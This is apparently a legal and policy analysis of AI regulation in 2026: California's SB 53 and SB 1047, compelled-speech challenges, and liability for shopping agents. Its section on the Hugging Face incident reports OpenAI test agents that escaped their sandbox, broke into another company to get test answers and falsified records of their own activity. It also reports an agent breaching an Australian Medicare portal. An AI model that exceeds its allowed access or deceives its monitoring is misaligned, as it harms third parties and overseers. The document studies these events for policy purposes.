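Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, describes SB 53's main weakness this way: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that promises little can easily keep its promise. The law may even discourage good plans, because the attorney general can enforce a precise commitment more easily than a vague one. A developer that promises to test every model for 200 hours before release and stops at 150 has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and stops at 20 hours probably hasn't.

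ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their plans. ARI, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The two accusations against OpenAI support this prediction, since both came from a small nonprofit comparing public documents.

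Supporters of the law first point to its flexibility. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If a legislature had prescribed particular tests in 2025, companies might now have to run tests that every leading model passes. This is a persuasive argument against prescribing test methods, but a weaker one against prescribing the subjects a plan must address. The EU code sets a list of risks that companies must cover and leaves most of the methods to them.

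A second defense is that these laws produce evidence for later ones. Casper and colleagues argue this for process rules in general, and Singer and colleagues (2026) argue it for SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. How much lawmakers learn depends on what companies must disclose. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. Because there are so few large developers and the law defines incidents so narrowly, the report could contain very little. *Trust but Verify* says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

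The third reply, summarized in the title of the Carnegie report, is that companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. SB 53 lets companies design their practices but provides for little checking. It gives no official the right to enter a company, examine a model or repeat a test, so the state must use its general powers of investigation, as it did with the subpoena. Singer and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. Several contributors to the report have since moved to OpenAI, Anthropic or the state office that receives the reports companies file under the law, which gives them useful experience but also an interest in how the law turns out.

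Illinois's audits supply some of the missing verification. An auditor can discover that Tarn stopped testing at 150 hours. But an auditor who checks only compliance would have to pass the rival that stopped at 20, because it complied with its own plan, so audits address broken promises better than weak ones. Publication does more about weak plans, because customers, investors and lawmakers can compare companies' plans. It is uncertain whether they will care enough to make a company improve its plan.

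### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have accepted closer inspection than any state requires. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

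An embedded evaluator can check things that no published framework would reveal, such as whether engineers ignore an alarm. In November, METR used internal data to conclude that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which readers could not have known from the report alone. But METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it when the findings become inconvenient.

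The September 2026 accord between the White House and the AI industry is also voluntary, but SB 53 could make such commitments enforceable without a new law. If a large developer promises evaluators access in its framework, it must keep that promise until it changes the framework and explains why. If it only tells the public that evaluators have full access when they don't, the ban on misleading statements may apply. Because developers must follow their frameworks, a cautious company has a reason to leave voluntary promises out.

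### When forced disclosure is forced speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may generally require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Other laws that compel a company to speak usually have to pass strict scrutiny, a harder test.

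*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a disclosure law can fall outside the exception. California required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, harassment, disinformation and foreign political interference, and how they enforced their rules. The federal appeals court covering California held that the reports made companies express views on contested political subjects, which went beyond disclosing the terms of a service. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and the requirement would probably fail it. California later settled and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

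An opponent of SB 53 could argue that it does the same. Whether a model might escape human control is disputed, and a company that considers the idea absurd must still publish how it assesses and manages the risk. The same appeals court's decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) gives this argument some support. That case concerned a law that made online businesses write assessments of how their services might harm children, and the court treated this as compelled speech too, even though the assessments were confidential. California's summaries on internal use may therefore be open to challenge even though the public never sees them.

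The state would have good answers. Release dates, use restrictions and test scores are facts about a product. SB 53 doesn't require companies to give an opinion about what users may say, and a company is free to write that it considers a risk negligible. Preventing mass deaths is also about as strong an interest as a government can assert, and the law's main duties apply to a handful of large companies. The duty to follow the framework regulates conduct, so it is easier to defend than the duty to publish the framework. If a court struck down only the publication duty, the law's severability clause would preserve the remaining provisions, but groups like the Midas Project would lose the documents they use to catch violations.

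In December 2025, xAI also challenged another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI's complaint calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and says the datasets are valuable because they are not public. This is partly an argument about property, and it would apply even to a disclosure that was factual and uncontroversial. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument because it lets companies redact their trade secrets, but each redaction removes information an outsider might have used to check the company's claims.

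## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and datasets. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack. The attack didn't result from a customer's request, and one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The case resembles the overnight work at Tarn, the invented developer, except that the damage reached another company.

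### How the break-in became public

OpenAI was testing how well models could exploit flaws in software. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters that protect its public products. The agents were supposed to work without open access to the internet, but they gained it, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI (2026) attributes the attack to a combination of models, including the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

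About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The agents reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some code repositories, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to the software it shipped. The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. No one is known to have been injured.

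Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had gone to the police, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. OpenAI said in its statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But according to California's later complaint against the company, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. The difference matters because legal reporting deadlines usually run from discovery.

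Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, twelve days before the first action Hugging Face recorded. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

### No recipient and no release

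The output rules in earlier cases apply when something reaches a person, such as a forged photograph, a false search summary or a message to a teenager, but nobody received anything from these agents. A legislature could define "output" to include actions, as the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system does, but it would still have to say which actions are unlawful. Hacking statutes already forbid entering a computer without permission, but they generally depend on intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

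Product liability fits poorly too, because Hugging Face was not using the agents and OpenAI had not put the prototype on the market. The EU's revised product liability directive does cover lost data, but not data used for professional purposes. An ordinary negligence claim looks more promising. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI in Georgia partly because he couldn't say what the company should have done differently. Hugging Face could point to the June 27 alert and argue that a careful company would have stopped the test.

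Capability rules failed for a different reason with each model. The prototype was never meant for release, so it would not have come up for review under the president's June order, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models probably didn't cover it either. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 Sol for broad release on July 8 after an informal review, a day before the first recorded action at Hugging Face. But it cleared a product with filters, and the evaluation ran without them. OpenAI had rated Sol below its "critical" level for hacking because the model had not completed a browser attack on its own, but at Hugging Face hundreds of agents worked together, some of them running on a stronger model.

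A stricter capability rule wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack. Any law based on dangerous abilities needs somebody to test for them, and this attack arose from such a test. The more often a law requires developers to test how well their models can hack, the more it also needs process rules about where and how they run those tests.

### The attack under SB 53's incident definition

SB 53 does extend to models a developer uses only internally, and it gives the developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". At a hearing of the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Each of the four kinds of incident in the statute, whose text AGORA reproduces, has a condition that excludes the attack or might exclude it:

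| Kind of incident | What fits | What excludes the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal | Very little, since the agents wanted test answers | "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | A cyberattack without human oversight, by models that evaded control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
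| Loss of control of a model | Agents left their test environment and attacked another company | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Agents falsified some records of their own activity | Possibly "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The injury requirement rules out the first and third kinds. It also produces odd results. A developer that lost control of a frontier model running a warehouse robot would have to report it if the robot broke a worker's arm, but it doesn't have to report 700 agents inside another company's servers.

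The break-in falls short of the second kind only in scale. The agents' conduct matches two entries in the statute's list almost exactly: a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight" and escape from the developer's control. SB 53 counts intangible property, so the datasets might qualify. But copying a dataset leaves the owner's copy intact, and nothing in the public record suggests a loss near $1 billion.

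The fourth kind is the closest fit because it requires no injury or damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the statute "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behavior is deceiving the developer to get past its controls. OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on flawed software. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applies, since a company that tells a model to hack and weakens its refusals might expect it to attack the test environment as well. But the legislature wrote "designed", so it isn't enough that a test was likely to elicit the behavior.

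The outcome therefore depends on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute doesn't specify a baseline. Compared with what people believed before July, the estimated risk rose, since OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and wrote that it implied abilities previously seen in theory "do apply in real-world settings". The baseline could also be the danger from the same agents if they had stayed in their test environment. Agents with internet access and stolen credentials are more dangerous than contained ones, but these were pursuing a narrow goal, and it is hard to show that a loss above $1 billion became materially more likely. The emergency office's conclusion is sound for the first three kinds of incident and debatable for the fourth. A developer that has to make the first judgment itself will usually choose the reading that requires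 no report.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is reasonable for the many incidents in which an AI company is the victim, but in this case OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

Even a report on time would have had limited value. If the deadline ran from OpenAI's public statement on July 21, the report would have been due on August 5. If it ran from the June 27 alert, the report would have been due on July 12, while the attack was still going on, but the staff who saw the alert had not recognized how serious it was. Either way, the report would have gone to the state in confidence, and SB 53 does not require a developer to notify a company attacked by its model.

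### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had several ways to trigger a report.

SB 1047's text mostly supports him on reporting. The bill defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both describe the attack well, because OpenAI had asked the agents for solutions to a hacking exercise, not to break into another company. The definition didn't require injury or deception, and it didn't exclude evaluations.

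The phrase about increased risk has the same baseline problem as SB 53's wording, but it would have been easier to satisfy because the bill didn't require a "material" increase and set the damage threshold at $500 million. The models would also have had to exceed both the compute and the cost thresholds. OpenAI's strongest models probably do, though the company hasn't published the figures. OpenAI would have had to report to the attorney general within 72 hours, as Inside Global Tech notes. That period began when the developer learned of an incident or had reason to believe one had occurred, so OpenAI would have had less room to wait until it was certain.

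It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill would have required developers to assess a model before using it and banned them from using an unreasonably risky one, but both rules exempted use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. A hacking test would be exempt unless it was unreasonable to run it in that environment. A court could have found that it was unreasonable, especially after June 27, but only once the harm had happened.

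The duties that began before training, such as having a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down, had no such exemption. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, considers these preventive duties and the bill's yearly audits most important.

SB 1047's audits would have made a practical difference after the incident. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed it at OpenAI's invitation and on its conditions. Their review covered only June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to unredacted material and a duty to identify violations. However, the first audits were not due until 2026, and an auditor who visited that spring might have seen nothing wrong.

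### Proposals to amend SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI is the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

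The request uses its own narrow definition of an incident: conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits easily, and the word "could" means that conduct can qualify before it causes actual harm. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, but that might not count, because a public website may hold no confidential information. An agent that deleted a hospital's records without reading them might also fall outside the definition. An attack on the developer's own systems would fall outside it too, although California says that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems.

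Newsom's office responded to criticism of the law by saying it "was designed to be updated". But the yearly review by the state's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and none of these is why the attack wasn't reportable. The legislature would have to rewrite the definition of "critical safety incident" on its own initiative, and OpenAI's request arrived ten days before the legislature's 2026 deadline for passing bills. No amendment had been reported by early December.

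Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A broader definition of an incident would require companies to report more incidents, but it wouldn't help the state find out when a company had failed to report one.

### California's lawsuit

In August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then issued a subpoena under its consumer protection laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. No court had ruled on the case by early December.

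The suit relies on two old, general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community. Neither requires an injured person, a billion dollars in damage or a model above a compute threshold, so the limits that kept the attack outside SB 53's reporting duty don't apply to the suit.

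The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges deception, because OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

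OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and described the company's response as "extensive and transparent" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their own agents entered other organizations' systems. These disclosures may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but they don't bear on the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI itself told the public.

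The nuisance claim is the more ambitious of the two. A break-in at one company is normally a private wrong, for which that company can sue. To show that this one harmed the public, the complaint lists attacks on other targets and argues that the testing endangers anything connected to the internet. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court held former makers of lead paint responsible for promoting it for use in homes. But that case concerned a hazard already present in many houses, while much of the danger here is harm that future tests might cause.

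The fines could be small, depending on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions. A court could also count each person who received a misleading statement, which might produce a much larger sum.

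An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines. A judge who granted one would in effect be writing a process rule for a single company, after the harm and without a technical agency's help. OpenAI could reasonably object that no statute had specified beforehand what a safe test environment required. The state's answer is that a company doesn't need a special statute to know it shouldn't let its tests lead to attacks on other people's computers.

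### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By November the government was planning stricter rules for AI. California's complaint appears to refer to the same breach when it mentions attacks on foreign government databases of sensitive health information.

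Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team and defensive software, caught the intruders within days and told the public within a week. The Australian government learned of the Medicare portal breach only after about three months. Ordinary data-breach laws, including California's and Australia's, put the duty to notify mainly on the organization that held the data, because it is usually the first to know. But when a developer's agent is the intruder, the first evidence may be in the developer's records.

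SB 53 would not have helped Australia, because the breach caused no known injury and any report would have gone to a California office with no duty to pass it on. The definition OpenAI proposed in August would probably cover the breach, since the portal held confidential data. But Australia would benefit only if the amendment also required developers to notify the organizations their agents had entered.

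A short reporting deadline would have reduced the three-month delay only if OpenAI knew about the breach early. If it knew in June, a 15-day limit would have required a report by mid-July. If it found the breach only while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, most of the delay came from weak monitoring. Australia could require foreign developers to notify its government directly, and it has some leverage over OpenAI because the company sells its products there. It would be much harder for Australia to make a developer in California monitor its experiments closely enough to detect the incidents it must report.

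## Agents that shop and make agreements for their users

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Agents sold to the public raise a different problem, because they can do exactly what their user asked and still have someone else object, or make an expensive mistake while acting for the user. In August 2026 a US appeals court issued one of the first rulings on such an agent, a shopping assistant from the AI company Perplexity. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon's computers.

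### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* that when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

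Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this afterward. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the Assistant and so let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity answered that login details stay on the user's device and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads". Amazon has its own shopping assistants, so it had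 a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep a rival out.

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably succeed and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she treated Amazon's refusal as decisive, even if the user had given permission. The appeals court paused the order eight days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

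On August 4 the appeals court threw out the order. Smith reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool, so someone must have used it to access Amazon's computers. The panel concluded that the user had done so, because only the browser on the user's machine contacts Amazon's servers directly, and Perplexity's servers never do. It added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime.

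MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the August ruling concerned only a temporary order.

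### When the user agrees and the website doesn't

The appeals court found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. It therefore didn't need to decide whose authorization Perplexity would have required, and it did not hold that a user's permission is enough.

Both the customer, who controls the account, and Amazon, which owns the computers that store it, can claim to give that authorization. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court considered a similar conflict. Power ran a site that combined a person's social networks on one page, and it used its members' Facebook accounts, with their consent, to send messages to their friends. The court held that Facebook could revoke Power's access despite the members' consent, and that Power broke the law by continuing after it received a letter telling it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked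 by the Platform* (2026) notes that this applies even where users have shared their passwords.

The court in *Power Ventures* compared the situation to a bank customer lending a friend the key to a safe deposit box. If the friend turns up with a shotgun, the bank can ban him from the building, because the customer's consent covers only the contents of the box. The decision is still binding in California and the other western states the court covers.

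A developer's position may therefore depend on where its software runs. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, sells two versions of a shopping agent. One runs in a browser on the customer's laptop. The other runs in a browser on Tarn's servers, logs in with the customer's password, and keeps shopping when the laptop is off. The August ruling probably protects the first version, but the second looks much more like Power, even though both could buy the same goods and see the same account data. Smith expressly left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the website.

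EFF, a digital-rights group whose joint brief the court quoted, calls the result legally and technically correct. The ruling is persuasive as a reading of an anti-hacking law, because sending a helper into one's own account is not much like breaking in. But it is a poor basis for a general rule on agents, since a browser's location has little to do with how much harm an agent can cause. The panel seems to have recognized this, writing that it was not creating a legal regime for agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence.

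### Amazon turns to its terms of service

The panel noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its contracts with users. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. That accusation could affect the hacking claim too, because the August ruling depended on the evidence then available about how Comet works. No ruling on the new complaint had been reported by early December.

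The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove it from Muse. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

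Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an app that advertises a restaurant's menu better than it fits a person who sends someone to collect a meal. It does explain why a website might object even to a harmless agent. Amazon arranges its pages to recommend products and show advertisements, and an agent can skip both.

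A contract helps Amazon less than the CFAA does, because the people who clearly agreed to Amazon's terms are its customers, whom it has little wish to sue. To hold the developer liable, Amazon has to show that the developer also accepted the terms or wrongfully led customers to break them. Blocking agents is quicker than suing, but it works only if Amazon can tell which visitors are agents.

### Who is responsible for an automated act

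Perplexity benefited from the idea that its agent was the user's tool. Older law on automated transactions starts from the same idea, and under it the user usually bears the losses from the tool's mistakes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot advised Moffatt to book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called that "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812,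 including interest and fees.

The tribunal in *Moffatt* found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably believed it. People often cite the decision as proof that a chatbot can bind a company to a contract, but it didn't rest on contract law. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though few of them seem likely to accept the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

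US law deals with contracts more directly. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can make a contract even if nobody knew about the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

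E-SIGN doesn't specify when an action is attributable to someone. Under UETA's official comments, a program is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had simple programs in mind, such as software that reorders stock when a shelf runs low. They also foresaw programs that could learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

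Despite its name, an electronic agent isn't an agent under the law of agency. That law applies when one person, the principal, asks another to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other agrees. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, excludes computer programs because they can't have rights or obligations. Software can't consent to a job, owe its user loyalty or pay damages with its own money.

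Agency law protects a principal, such as an employer, in ways that the rule about tools doesn't. A human assistant can bind an employer only with actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the employer's instructions. Apparent authority exists when the employer's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe the assistant may act. If the assistant has neither, the employer normally isn't bound, and the outsider can sue the assistant for claiming authority he didn't have.

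### One printer or forty

Suppose Ruth asks Tarn's shopping agent to buy one $200 printer. The agent misreads a quantity box and orders forty from an online shop, charging $8,000 to her card. Nobody at the shop looks at the order before it ships.

If Ruth had sent a human assistant who bought forty by mistake, the shop would have to show that he had apparent authority. It might succeed if she had given him an account in her name and let him order freely. If software made the same mistake, a court following UETA's comments would probably start by treating the order as Ruth's own, because she chose the tool, connected it to her account and set it to work, and the shop could not have known her instructions. She would then need a reason to escape the contract.

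UETA's error rule fits Ruth's case badly. It helps an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it. Ruth's own software made the mistake, and the shop probably displayed a confirmation page that the software clicked through.

The general law of mistake is more promising. US courts can release a person from a contract made under a serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcement would be grossly unfair, unless the mistaken person had accepted the risk. A human clerk should find it odd when a household that has only ever bought ink orders forty printers. But no clerk saw this order, so a court has to decide what a seller has reason to know when its sales are automated.

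Singapore's highest court faced that problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Because a program has no knowledge, the court looked at what the programmer who wrote the winning side's software had known. He had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the trades stood. Ruth would probably lose under that approach. An American court might be more generous to her if it thought a careful shop would have flagged such an order. Ruth's case would be much stronger if the shop had hidden instructions on its page for agents to buy in bulk, because the shop would then have caused the mistake.

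The United Nations' trade law commission offered countries a clearer rule in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. The other side can't rely on an automated act if it knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected that act. The rule binds nobody until a country enacts it, but it would restore some of the protection Ruth would have had with a human assistant.

The shop's returns policy may matter more in practice than any of this. If the shop charges a 15% fee to take back 39 printers, Ruth loses $1,170. In the European Union, consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage.

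Ruth could then try to recover the money from Tarn. US courts usually don't allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial losses, and the EU's new product liability rules exclude them too. That leaves her contract with Tarn, which may cap Tarn's liability at a month's subscription. She would have a better chance if Tarn had advertised that the agent never buys more than its user requests, since she could then sue over a broken promise or misleading advertising. If Ruth gets out of the order, the shop bears the cost of shipping the printers. The shop can't sue the software for exceeding its authority, and it has no contract with Tarn.

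Treating the agent as a tool therefore works well in *Moffatt*, where an airline chose the software and could test it. It works less well for Ruth, who knows far less about the agent than Tarn does and can do little to improve it. Perplexity's successful defense creates the same problem for its customers, because if a visit to Amazon is the user's act, a mistaken purchase during that visit looks like the user's act too. The appeals court decided only who had accessed Amazon's computers, which leaves room to avoid this result.

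### Loyalty, access and identity

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a bill to address both platforms blocking agents and agents that can't be trusted. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* described his AI AGENT Act as a draft in June 2026, and Axios later reported that he had introduced it. According to his office's summary, *AI AGENT Act*, approved agents would get guaranteed, secure access to certain large online platforms. In return, they would have to act in their user's interest, use personal data only as far as strictly necessary, and show websites that they had valid authorization. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents and could quickly restrict those that abused consumers' trust.

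If Amazon were a covered platform, it could no longer use its terms of service to exclude every outside agent, but it would get the identification that Perplexity refused to provide. The right of access and the identification requirement depend on each other, because a developer that must identify its agent without a right of access is helping Amazon block it, and a platform that must admit unidentified agents can't stop the dangerous ones.

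The duty of loyalty would give Ruth little protection. An agent would breach it by picking a worse printer because the seller pays Tarn a commission. Ordering forty printers by accident is careless, and the law of human agents treats care as a separate duty. Warner's summary promises protection from "abuse or misuse" of agents but doesn't mention compensation for honest errors.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, focuses on organizations that run agents on their networks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. These would cover verifying what agents do, evaluating their security, and keeping tamper-proof logs. Organizations would also maintain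 a machine-readable inventory of their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, although the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. A log could show whether Ruth had typed "1" or "40", but it would not determine who pays.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a more ambitious plan in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). A person can't sue without knowing whom to sue, so states require companies to register a name and an address where they accept legal papers. Hadfield would have agents register in a similar way, so that each has a public, traceable identity. If lawmakers made the user or the developer responsible for an agent's acts, the register would link the agent to that person. If they eventually let agents own property and make contracts in their own name, the register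 would record each agent's assets, and the agent would need enough money or insurance to pay claims.

Businesses dealing with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid. Canceling the registration would then stop the agent from trading, because nobody could lawfully deal with it. Private identity schemes can do some of this, but Hadfield argues that they bind only their members, while an agent may harm people outside the scheme.

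Registration would add little in Ruth's case, since the shop already has her name and card number. It would help a small supplier who receives a large order by email from an agent with no known owner. Registration would be hard to enforce against agents that pass as people. A shop can demand a registration number from software that identifies itself as software, but Comet's Assistant appeared to Amazon as an ordinary browser. Websites could require every visitor to prove that they are a person or a registered agent, but this would considerably reduce the privacy of people who shop for themselves.

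| Proposal | Who has duties | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Agent providers and large platforms | Process, through registration, data limits and proof of authorization; the duty of loyalty also reaches what the agent does |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organizations deploying agents, mostly voluntarily | Process |
| Hadfield's agent register | Those responsible for agents, and businesses dealing with them | Process, with a register that could also enforce rules about conduct |

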